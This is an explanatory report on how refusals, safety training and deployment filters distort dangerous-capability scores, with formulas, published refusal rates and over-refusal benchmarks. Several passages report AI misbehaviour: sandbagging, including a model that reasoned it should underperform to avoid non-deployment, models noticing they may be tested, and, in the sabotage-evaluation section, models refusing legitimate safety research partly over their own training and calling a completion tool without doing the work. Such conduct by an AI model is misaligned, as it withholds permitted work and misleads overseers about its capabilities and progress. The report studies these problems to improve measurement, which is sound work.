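# Refusals and Safety Training as Confounds in Measuring AI Capability

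## What a capability test measures when a model can decline

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as planning a cyberattack or solving the technical problems that keep an amateur from making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run their own, and both use the scores to judge how much protection the model needs. In most of the tests, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and reports the share it gets right. But developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many put filters in front of them. A low score can therefore come from a model that lacks the knowledge or from one that has it and did not answer. This makes refusal a confound, a second cause that affects the score alongside the capability the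 evaluator wants to measure.

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model, as an open question, why one strain of a dangerous virus spreads more easily than another, and the model replies that it cannot help with that. The scoring script finds no match with the reference answer and records a zero, as it would for a wrong answer. The evaluator learns almost nothing about the model's knowledge of virology from this result alone.

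*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. It used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and posed each question both in open-ended form and with four options from which the model had to pick a letter. The open-ended format produced a substantial number of refusals, but the model almost never refused when it had to pick a letter. In the letter format, it was about as accurate on the questions it had mostly declined in open-ended form as on those it had never declined, and in several subject areas it did as well or better on the declined ones. The refusals had therefore hidden knowledge, though how much is less clear, because picking the right letter out of four is easier than writing out the answer.

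### Unable, unwilling or holding back

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and willingness is whether it attempts a task it is given. An output counts as an attempt at a question if it changes when the substance of the question changes but stays the same when only the wording does, so "tries" need not imply anything about an inner life. To claim that a model has a capability is to claim that it succeeds at tasks of a certain kind if it attempts them. A wrong answer from a real attempt is evidence against that claim, but a refusal, in which the model or a filter declines the task, is not an attempt and so is not evidence either way.

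Partial compliance is harder to detect than most refusals. The model answers but omits, blurs or weakens the part it treats as risky, for instance by giving a laboratory protocol with the right outline and none of the quantities. A script that searches for phrases like "I can't help" will count this as an attempt, and the answer will then score poorly. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested frontier models on biological research prompts, 30.2% of trials ended in a direct or indirect refusal and another 15.8% in partial compliance. The evaluator's choice of labels also affects how such answers are counted. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorted replies to harmless requests into compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusal and full refusal, and counted an unhelpful reply as compliance. That makes sense for a study of whether models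 refuse too much, but a study of capability would need to look more closely at the unhelpful replies, because a weak answer may come from a model that lacks the knowledge or from one that has it but leaves it out or weakens it.

A model sandbags when it deliberately gives a wrong answer where it could have given a right one, while appearing to make an honest attempt. In *AI Sandbagging* (2025), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when prompted, do badly on tests of dangerous capability while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that the system prompt in this experiment told the model to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information. The experiment therefore shows that models can sandbag on request, but not how often they would do so unasked.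 The critique also describes a less direct case, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and then told it that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct. Its performance dropped, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Ignorance cannot easily explain a multiple-choice score well below chance. Someone who knows nothing and guesses among four options gets about 25% right, and to score well below that, a respondent has to recognise the right answers to avoid them. Forensic neuropsychologists have used this principle for decades to detect people who feign impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models instructed to underperform, but the models drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near chance therefore does not rule out sandbagging.

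### How refusals get into a system

Safety training builds refusals into the model itself. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then trains it on examples of good conduct and human ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to decline dangerous requests. This later stage seems to change mainly how the model uses its knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, before and after removing their safeguards, and found that compliance rose sharply while accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

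Instructions can add refusals without further training. An operator can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that when this prompt included the refusal policy, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. An evaluator who runs the same weights without the prompt will get a different refusal rate.

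A deployment filter is a separate classifier that screens requests or outputs and can block them. Filters may account for most of what looks like a model's caution. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks adapted from published biology. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the attempts, and the model itself declined only 4%. The model's own refusal rate could differ from 4%, because the filter acted first and nobody saw what the model would have done with the blocked requests.

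Some filters give no sign that they have acted. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, covered twelve models and recorded empty-response rates from 0 to 78.6%, which it attributes largely to silent filtering by providers. A script that expects an answer will score an empty response as a failure. *FUSE* notes that a provider can use a filter to improve its service's safety score without changing the underlying capability. A provider may also pass a blocked request to a weaker fallback model, in which case part of the score belongs to that model.

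A model's safeguards are its trained refusals and filters, and an evaluator who wants to measure what the model can do without them has to test something other than the released product. The developer can supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests; *Mis generalization of helpful only fine tuning* cites testing for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biosecurity as one reason such models exist. The developer can instead switch off the deployment filters and leave the model itself unchanged, including its trained refusals. With an open-weight model, outsiders can make a refusal-ablated model by altering its internals to suppress refusals. Anyone with ordinary access can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Each of these substitutes may differ from the released model in more than its willingness to answer.

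### The arithmetic of a score with refusals in it

Take a test of *N* items, of which the system refuses *R* and answers *C* correctly. The refusal rate is *R*/*N*. Answered-only accuracy is *C*/(*N* − *R*), the correct answers divided by the items that got an answer. Zero-scored accuracy is *C*/*N*, which counts every refusal as wrong. Multiplying the share of items answered, (*N* − *R*)/*N*, by answered-only accuracy cancels the term *N* − *R* and leaves *C*/*N*, so that

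zero-scored accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × answered-only accuracy.

If a model refuses 30 out of 100 questions and gets 80% of the other 70 right, its accuracy with refusals scored as zero is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A model that answers every question and gets 56% right has the same score, as does one that refuses 44% of the questions and answers the rest correctly.

The score can also fall while capability rises. Suppose the next version of the model refuses 40% of the questions but gets 90% of the rest right. It scores 54%, and a reader who sees only the two totals will conclude that the new version knows slightly less. On a four-option test, refusals can also look like sandbagging. A model that refuses 80% of the questions and answers the rest with 80% accuracy scores 16%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, although it has not deliberately avoided any right answers. Evaluators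 therefore have to exclude refusals before interpreting a score below chance.

Gaps of this size occur in real results. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report a 20% refusal rate, 81.3% answered-only accuracy and 65.0% zero-scored accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical abstracts. The formula holds exactly for any test, but it does not make answered-only accuracy a measure of capability. In the example, the 80% describes only the 70 questions the model answered. The 30 it refused may be harder or easier, so the model could have got anywhere from 56 to 86 right if it had answered all 100.

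*The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a product of the same form for a different purpose, multiplying a model's compliance with harmful requests by its accuracy to get what it calls effective dangerous capability. In biology, this score stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models tested, but it grew with model size once the safeguards were removed. The product is an estimate here rather than an identity, because the accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions and the compliance from requests for harmful help. It assumes that a model that agrees to a dangerous request will carry it out about as well as it answers multiple-choice questions.

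### What the evaluator wants to know

Whether 56% is the wrong number depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For an evaluator asking what the model could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole its weights, a refusal is measurement error, a missing observation scored as zero. For an evaluator asking what a user of the released product gets, a refusal is part of the result, because the user receives no help. Dropping the refused items would then credit the product with answers it does not give.

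In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) use this difference to argue for testing models both before and after safeguards are added. A test before safeguards approximates the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access, gained for example through jailbreaks, fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a model, or theft of the weights by hackers or insiders. A test after safeguards estimates what an adversary can do through the restricted product. It gives only a lower bound, because new jailbreaks keep appearing and no tester finds them all. Tests before safeguards have a similar weakness, since testers can't be sure they have elicited everything a model can do.

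Even if safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a dangerous answer out of a model, the capability would still be worth measuring, because someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. For a user who can only type into a chat window, it is fair to object that such a capability is not worth measuring and that it would be odd to say the model still "can" give the answer.

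A case study in Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) measured knowledge and compliance separately in the same models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with WMDP's chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote those questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on the original questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the rewritten requests and o1 with less than 15%. These models are now old, and the researchers stress that their thresholds for acceptable risk were only illustrative. However, someone who ran only the second test would have judged o1 much less dangerous than GPT-4o, which is reasonable for a product behind an API but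 badly wrong for a stolen copy.

The reverse case, a model with little dangerous knowledge and weak refusals, is less alarming. Such a model may be safe to release, but Bowen and colleagues read the weak refusals as a sign that the developer needs better safeguards before it deploys a more capable successor. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what an open-weight model is trained to refuse and what it can do with its safeguards removed.

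Some developers have begun to report on capabilities and safeguards separately. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, planned to publish safeguards reports alongside its capabilities reports and to base decisions on new models on both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how developers describe chemical and biological evaluations, calls for more detail about each test. It says developers should state which safeguards were active on each version tested, whether and how hard testers tried to get around them, and how far refusals affected the result. Without those details, a score of 56% in a model report could reflect either what the model is able to do or what its safeguards allow.

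## Measuring how often a model refuses hazardous questions

Tests of dangerous capability range from answering four-option multiple-choice questions to breaking into a computer, and models refuse them at very different rates. The rate depends on the subject of the test, the form of the answer, and how many chances the model gets to decline.

### What the main tests ask for

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option questions written by experts: 1,273 on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They are proxies because they test knowledge an attacker would need without asking for help with an attack. A model might refuse questions on these subjects, but evaluators usually tell it to reply with a single letter, which leaves little room for refusing.

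The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it includes knowledge with possible harmful uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A model that refuses a VCT question is therefore probably reacting to the subject, not to anything overtly dangerous in the question. *RefusalBench* notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialities. If a newer frontier model scored far below o3, an evaluator should suspect that it refused questions before suspecting that it didn't know the answers.

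LAB-Bench is closer to everyday science. According to *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), LAB-Bench tasks include interpreting figures and troubleshooting molecular biology protocols. Most refusals on such a test would be over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

Agentic tests give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work through a task over many turns. Cybench, the main example in cybersecurity, uses 39 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each one, the agent must solve an attack problem inside a sealed-off environment, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a web application, and submit a hidden string of text as proof. The task is openly an attack, and the agent can refuse at any turn, whereas a question-and-answer test gives it only one chance to refuse per question. An agent with a 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 turns, independently,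 would refuse in about a third of its attempts.

Liu and colleagues built ABC-Bench to test agents on biology in the same way, with three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, which is routine laboratory work but could also be used for harm. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a script for a laboratory robot. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent can get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

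### Published refusal rates

A search found no refusal rates for 2025 and 2026 frontier models on WMDP, the VCT or LAB-Bench. This gap matters because leading models now score so close together that a few refusals could change their order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 48.3% to 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a companion to the VCT, with the top five models within one percentage point of each other. A model that would otherwise score 61% can lose a full point by refusing fewer than 2% of the questions. The report recommends considering accuracy with refusals excluded alongside raw accuracy and refusal rates.

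The evidence for agentic tests is much better. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each Cybench challenge three times, for 117 attempts per model, and scored refusals as failures. Liu and colleagues ran each ABC-Bench task ten times and left refusals out of their scores. To make the results comparable, the table gives one score that counts refusals as failures and one that leaves them out. The first is the published score in the Cybench rows, and the second is the published score in the Fragment Design rows. The other score in each row is calculated from the refusal rate.

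| Test | Model | Refusal rate | Zero-scored accuracy | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | no attempts |
| Cybench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Cybench | GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.3% | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5% | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| Cybench | GPT-5.5 | 6.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Cybench | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
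| Fragment Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 42% | 100% |
| Fragment Design | Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 34% | 71% |
| Fragment Design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Fragment Design | GPT-5.4 | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| Fragment Design | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 94% | 94% |

Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench attempts before using any tools, and Kassianik and colleagues say its 0% score is no evidence that it lacks the capability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11. Its 100% success rate on the attempts it didn't refuse is weak evidence of how it would do on the challenges it refused, which may well be harder.

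GPT-5.5's perfect answered-only score is also suspicious because some of its seven "refusals" may be ordinary failures. The researchers counted a failed attempt as a refusal if the agent's last message contained no tool call and matched a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. An agent that tried hard and then wrote that it was unable to find the answer could match that list too. If any of the seven were failures of this kind, GPT-5.5's true answered-only accuracy is lower. This is less of a worry for Sol, which averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt, far too few for it to have tried most of the challenges.

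The same agent setup also ran BOTS v1, a defensive test in which the agent investigates past attacks in security logs. Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 attempts and earned 88.4% of the points, while Sol refused in none and earned 91.4%. Both models could therefore work as security agents, and their refusals were linked to the offensive nature of Cybench.

In a later run, after the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, Sol's score on Cybench rose by 78 points to 87.2%, which suggests how much ability the refusals had hidden. Kassianik and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since the date and the provider's systems may also have changed. Sol's results on BOTS v1 support the warning. Its score there fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the same two runs, and a change in refusals can't explain the drop, because Sol had refused nothing on BOTS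 v1 in the first run. Still, a 12.6-point increase would account for only a small part of the rise on Cybench.

In ABC-Bench, refusals tracked the hazard of the task only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every Screening Evasion sample and Claude Opus 4 refused 90%, even though Liu and colleagues had written the prompt to hide the task's purpose. On the robot task, only GPT-5.4 refused anything, at 10%. Fragment Design fell in between, and the conclusion there depends on how refusals are scored. Claude Opus 4 scored 71% on the samples it answered, more than twice the human experts' average of 33%, but would have scored about 34%, close to that average, if refusals had counted as zero. On Screening Evasion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing and scored 39%, while the newer Claude models refused every sample and have no score, so the results cannot show the trend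 across generations once the models began to refuse.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and prompts. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tested agents on the genomic surveillance of pathogens, which is public health work. OpenAI's models refused 27 to 29% of the tasks under a harness called PI and 8 to 9% under Codex. If the models were equally accurate on the tasks they answered under each harness, the extra refusals alone would lower their score by about a fifth when refusals count as zero. Anthropic's models refused 18 to 31% and Google's 7 to 15%. xAI's never refused but had the lowest pass rates, at 14 to 16% of gradable attempts, so models that refuse less can also be less capable.

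*RefusalBench* cites a more extreme result from Cai and colleagues, who tested six frontier models as agents on protein design and found that three refused every task. In this kind of work, a refusal at any step prevents all later steps, so the evaluator does not get even a partial result to grade.

### Why asking for a letter suppresses refusals

Models that decline WMDP questions in open-ended form almost never do so when they have to pick a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues compared the two formats on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the open-ended version, they removed the options and reworded the questions that depended on them. They then sampled 10 replies per question from Llama and 8 from Qwen and searched the replies for refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they told the model to output only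 a letter and counted a refusal if its most likely next token (a piece of text) was not A, B, C or D.

Their counts imply that about 10% of Llama's open-ended replies and about 1.3% of Qwen's were refusals. When the researchers grouped the questions by how often a model had refused them in open-ended form, they found no significant correlation between refusal rate and letter-format accuracy.

To see why, they used a technique called the tuned lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the tuned lens estimates what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. In the multiple-choice version, Llama's probability for the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version. The probability of a word that opens a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot", stayed near zero. Without the options, that probability rose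 gradually from about layer 11. The model therefore chose a letter in the multiple-choice version without first starting toward a refusal.

They also measured how close the model's internal state came to a "refusal direction". To find this direction, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that a layer computes, over prompts it refused and subtracted the average over prompts it answered. The cosine similarity between this direction and the activations on a new prompt is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For the questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended samples, the cosine was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34, so a question about weapons scored close to a harmless prompt when it came with the letter instruction.

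Both of these results are correlations. To test for causation, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (small components within the layers) that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. So the heads that contribute to the answer letter also make refusal less likely, but they explain only part of the effect, since refusal was still very unlikely when they were disabled.

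A further experiment separated the effect of the options from that of the instruction to give only a letter. When Llama saw the options and a sentence saying that the question was multiple-choice, the probability of the refusal word was still roughly 0.34 to 0.52 on the questions it tended to refuse. Adding the letter-only instruction reduced this to about 0.05. The options alone therefore do not prevent refusals, and many might return if an evaluator drops the letter-only instruction, for example to let the model explain its reasoning before it answers.

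This study provides limited evidence. Both models have only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models whose scores matter most. On Qwen, the cosine differences were weak and based on a few dozen refused questions, and disabling the heads did not restore refusals. The phrase matching probably also missed some refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a different phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals in a check of 200 replies from 32 models, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. If the list used on WMDP performed equally badly, Llama's true refusal rate would be nearer 17% than 10%. Some refused questions would also have been counted as never refused, making the two groups' accuracy look more alike than it was.

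The basic contrast holds despite these objections, because no plausible error in the phrase list could produce a 10% refusal rate in one format and almost none in the other. A multiple-choice score and an open-ended or agentic score can therefore differ for the same model without either being wrong. If a model did well on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and scored 0% on Cybench, as Fable 5 did, the evaluator would learn that it knows the field but refuses the tasks. The evaluator would still lack a measure of the model's agentic ability, since choosing the right letter does not show that it can carry out an attack.

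Multiple-choice tests can also trigger refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. One of them was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, where the refusals clustered in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. If a filter screens the question before the model reads it, instructions about the answer's format won't do much to prevent refusals.

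### Refusals in tests of sabotage

Refusals distort tests of a model's behavior as well as tests of its capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) places models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and checks whether they sabotage safety research. A model that declines the task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so each refusal removes an observation.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage by any of four models in its first round, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview objected to some of the research itself, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, said that an AI system should not take part in its own training, or said that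 the changes were too far-reaching to make without human approval. The purpose of the research drove most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the work would alter the model under test or a different one.

Some of these refusals would be easy to miss. When the models worked without a user, they could call a tool to report that they had finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often called it without attempting the task. A script that only checked for a submission would have recorded those tasks as completed. The models also sometimes reconsidered a refusal and did the task after two or three automatic messages asking them to continue. An evaluation that stops at the first refusal, as the Cybench runs did, would have counted those attempts as unsuccessful.

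In the simulation, a second model plays the users and the computer environment, and it can rewind the conversation and try another approach when the model under test refuses. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between what happened in the last branch, in any branch, and on average across branches. Counting only the last branch would understate refusals, because the second model keeps rewinding until it finds a version that the tested model accepts.

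Refusals had almost disappeared by the next round. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and reports near-zero refusals for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, and this is stronger evidence for these two models than for Sonnet 4.5 because they took on nearly all of the tasks in which they could have done harm. Kirk, Souly and colleagues report two things in the full paper of the same title that still weaken this evidence. All the models sometimes completed tasks only in part, and we cannot tell from a low refusal rate whether they could not finish or chose not to. The Opus 4.7 preview also mentioned notably often that it might be in a test. A model that suspects a test may agree to work that it would decline in ordinary use, so its refusal rate might be higher outside the simulation.

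### How to measure a refusal rate

An evaluator should put each item to the model several times under identical settings, because refusals vary from run to run. *RefusalBench* used five samples per prompt and *ABC-Bench* ten runs per task. Suppose two models each refuse half of all attempts, but one refuses the same half of the questions every time and the other refuses every question half the time. With ten samples per question, the second model has only about a one in a thousand chance of refusing a given question every time, so the evaluator can score nearly the whole test. For the first model, half of the test stays unmeasured however often the evaluator repeats it.

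The number of times a model refused each question is worth publishing, because the measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a question as refused. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that its developers think models should refuse, asking each model every question ten times. One of its analyses counts a question as refused only if the model refused all ten times, and another requires at least seven refusals. A model with a 90% chance of refusing each time would be counted as refusing about 35% of the questions under the first standard and about 99% under the second.

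The evaluator should then label each refusal by topic and question format. The topic labels show which parts of the test the score on the answered questions covers. If a model refuses all the virology questions and answers the rest, its accuracy on the answered questions may be high, but that accuracy doesn't measure its ability in virology. To measure the effect of format, the evaluator can ask a subset of the questions in both letter-only and open-ended form. People should also read a sample of the replies, because a phrase list can miss many refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* classified each run from its full record and reported the model's own refusals, the provider's blocks and the runs that went ahead as shares of the same total, so the three can be compared.

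The log should also include the harness, the system prompt and the date. *RefusalBench* tried four other system prompts on 36 of its questions. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other developers changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A hosted model's refusal rate may also change within months. When *BioTIER* repeated its test on four models in July 2026, they answered some questions they had refused in May and refused some they had answered. The changes were concentrated in different topics for different models.

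The last requirement is a control set of harmless items that match the hazardous ones in everything but the hazard. *RefusalBench* has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set poses the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models, the share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The overall rate does not show whether a model refused because of the hazard or because the topic was biology. To separate the two, *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on hazardous items minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0.

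*BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences, shows why the control matters. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost the same number of the 200 items, 94 and 89 respectively. But Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin items and 37 of the harmless ones, a difference of 20 percentage points, whereas Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, a difference of 53 points. Many of Sonnet 5's refusals had nothing to do with danger, which an evaluator with only the toxin items could not have known. If the control items are also about as hard as the hazardous ones, the model's accuracy on them gives a first estimate of how it would have done on the questions it refused.

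## Refusals of harmless work and other costs of safety training

Models refuse harmless questions as well as hazardous ones, so refusals can also lower scores on tests unrelated to dangerous capability. In a recent example, Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 medical exam questions in MedQA. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. On the questions it answered, Fable 5 got 96.6% right, slightly more than any of the others.

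The refused questions were not especially hard. Counting refusals, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 answered 36 of the 258 wrong and refused the other 222, so at least 179 of the refused questions were answered correctly by all three other models. A filter probably blocked many of the refused questions, but they lower the score either way.

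Most models refuse far fewer ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal if it explicitly declined to answer and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-4o, an older model, refused none of the questions in English but 2% of them in Zulu, so an English-only test would have missed its refusals.

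Training that has nothing to do with safety can also change how often a model refuses. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-70B to sound warmer reduced its refusals on 14,000 MedQA prompts from 633 to 50. The paper counted refusals using a list of phrases such as "as an AI", which can also appear in real answers, so the counts may be too high. If the counts are roughly right, the warmer model attempted about 4% more of the questions, and an evaluator who scored refusals as wrong could have mistaken this for better medical knowledge.

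Refusals were rare on BOTS v1, the defensive security test. Kassianik and colleagues recorded them in 2 of 93 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and in none by GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. A refusal did not necessarily lose the agent points, because it could still earn them if a later attempt succeeded.

Counting only refusals can also miss much of the help that users lose, because it leaves out partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, models complied only partially, giving hedged, incomplete answers, in 18.0% of trials on harmless protein-design prompts, compared with 13.5% on the riskiest ones. The rate was lower on the riskiest prompts partly because models refused more of them outright.

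### How much refusals lower a score

Suppose a model would get 85% of a 1,000-question test right but refuses 4% of the questions at random. It would have got about 34 of those 40 questions right, so its score falls by about 3.4 points, to 81.6%. In general, the loss is the refusal rate multiplied by the accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions. Refusing 4% of a test can therefore lower the score by at most 4 points, and it has no effect if the model would have got all of those questions wrong.

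The loss within one subject can be far larger. If the test has ten subjects of 100 questions each and all 40 refusals are in pharmacology, the overall score still falls by about 3.4 points, but the pharmacology score falls from 85% to 51%. The overall loss grows if the benchmark gives each subject equal weight and the refusals are concentrated in a small subject. If pharmacology has only 50 questions and the model refuses 40 of them, its score there falls to 17% and the average of the ten subject scores falls by 6.8 points, twice the loss from random refusals.

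On MedQA, questions from Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, made up 92.3% of those Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. These figures imply that it refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and about 3% of the rest. Its accuracy with refusals scored as zero would therefore be a reasonable measure of its clinical knowledge but a very poor measure of its basic-science knowledge.

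### Tests built to measure over-refusal

Researchers who study over-refusal write harmless prompts that look dangerous, because ordinary exams contain few of them. XSTest has 250 such prompts in ten categories, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because the wording resembles a question about explosives.

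The over-refusal rate on XSTest is the share of the 250 safe prompts that a model refuses. Some researchers combine this with its mistakes on the harmful prompts. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses the formula

error rate = (250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts answered.

A model that refuses everything has an error rate of 56%, and one that answers everything has an error rate of 44%. Readers cannot tell from the combined error rate whether a model tends to refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones, so evaluations should report the share of each mistake separately.

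The latest XSTest scores found for this report are for open-weight models. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 3% of the safe prompts. Models with added safety training refused from 0% to 61%, depending on the method. SafeChain, the method with no refusals of safe prompts, gave much weaker protection against harmful requests than most of the others.

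OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *RefusalBench* reports that OR-Bench's developers tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The only scores found are second-hand and now of historical interest, since they cover models from 2024 or earlier. On the harder prompts, tianpan.co's *The Alignment Tax* gives refusal rates of 91% for Claude 3 Opus and 6.7% for GPT-4o.

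FORTRESS pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for the crime's history. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard reports a risk score and an over-refusal score. For the risk score, three language models check each answer to an adversarial prompt against four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether it contains harmful information. The over-refusal score is the share of 500 harmless prompts that the tested model refuses, as judged by another language model. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the design to 1,235 pairs in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, so that researchers can separate the effects of language and cultural context.

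The newest over-refusal scores found on the FORTRESS leaderboard are for models from mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 refused 7.4% of the harmless prompts and had a risk score of 16.0. Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking refused 1.9% and had a risk score of 24.8, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.6% and had a risk score of 61.7. Opus 4 gave far less harmful help than Gemini but refused only slightly more harmless prompts, so developers can strengthen safeguards without a large rise in over-refusal.

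People can disagree about which cybersecurity requests are harmless. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) gives the example of scanning a network's ports, which both attackers and administrators do. It defines a model's false refusal rate as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking security requests that the model refuses, and plots this against the share of real attack requests that the model refuses. Most models tested had false refusal rates below 15%, but CodeLlama-70B's was 70%. No newer results turned up, although *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that later test sets also measure safety and usefulness together.

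A model's refusal rate on one test can't be used as its rate on another. GPT-4o refused 6.7% of OR-Bench's harder prompts, 1.7% of the harmless FORTRESS prompts and 0.4% of HealMed's medical questions. The model versions and counting methods may have differed, but most of the gap probably reflects how suspicious the prompts looked. An evaluator who wants to know how much refusals lowered a medical exam score has to count the refusals on that exam.

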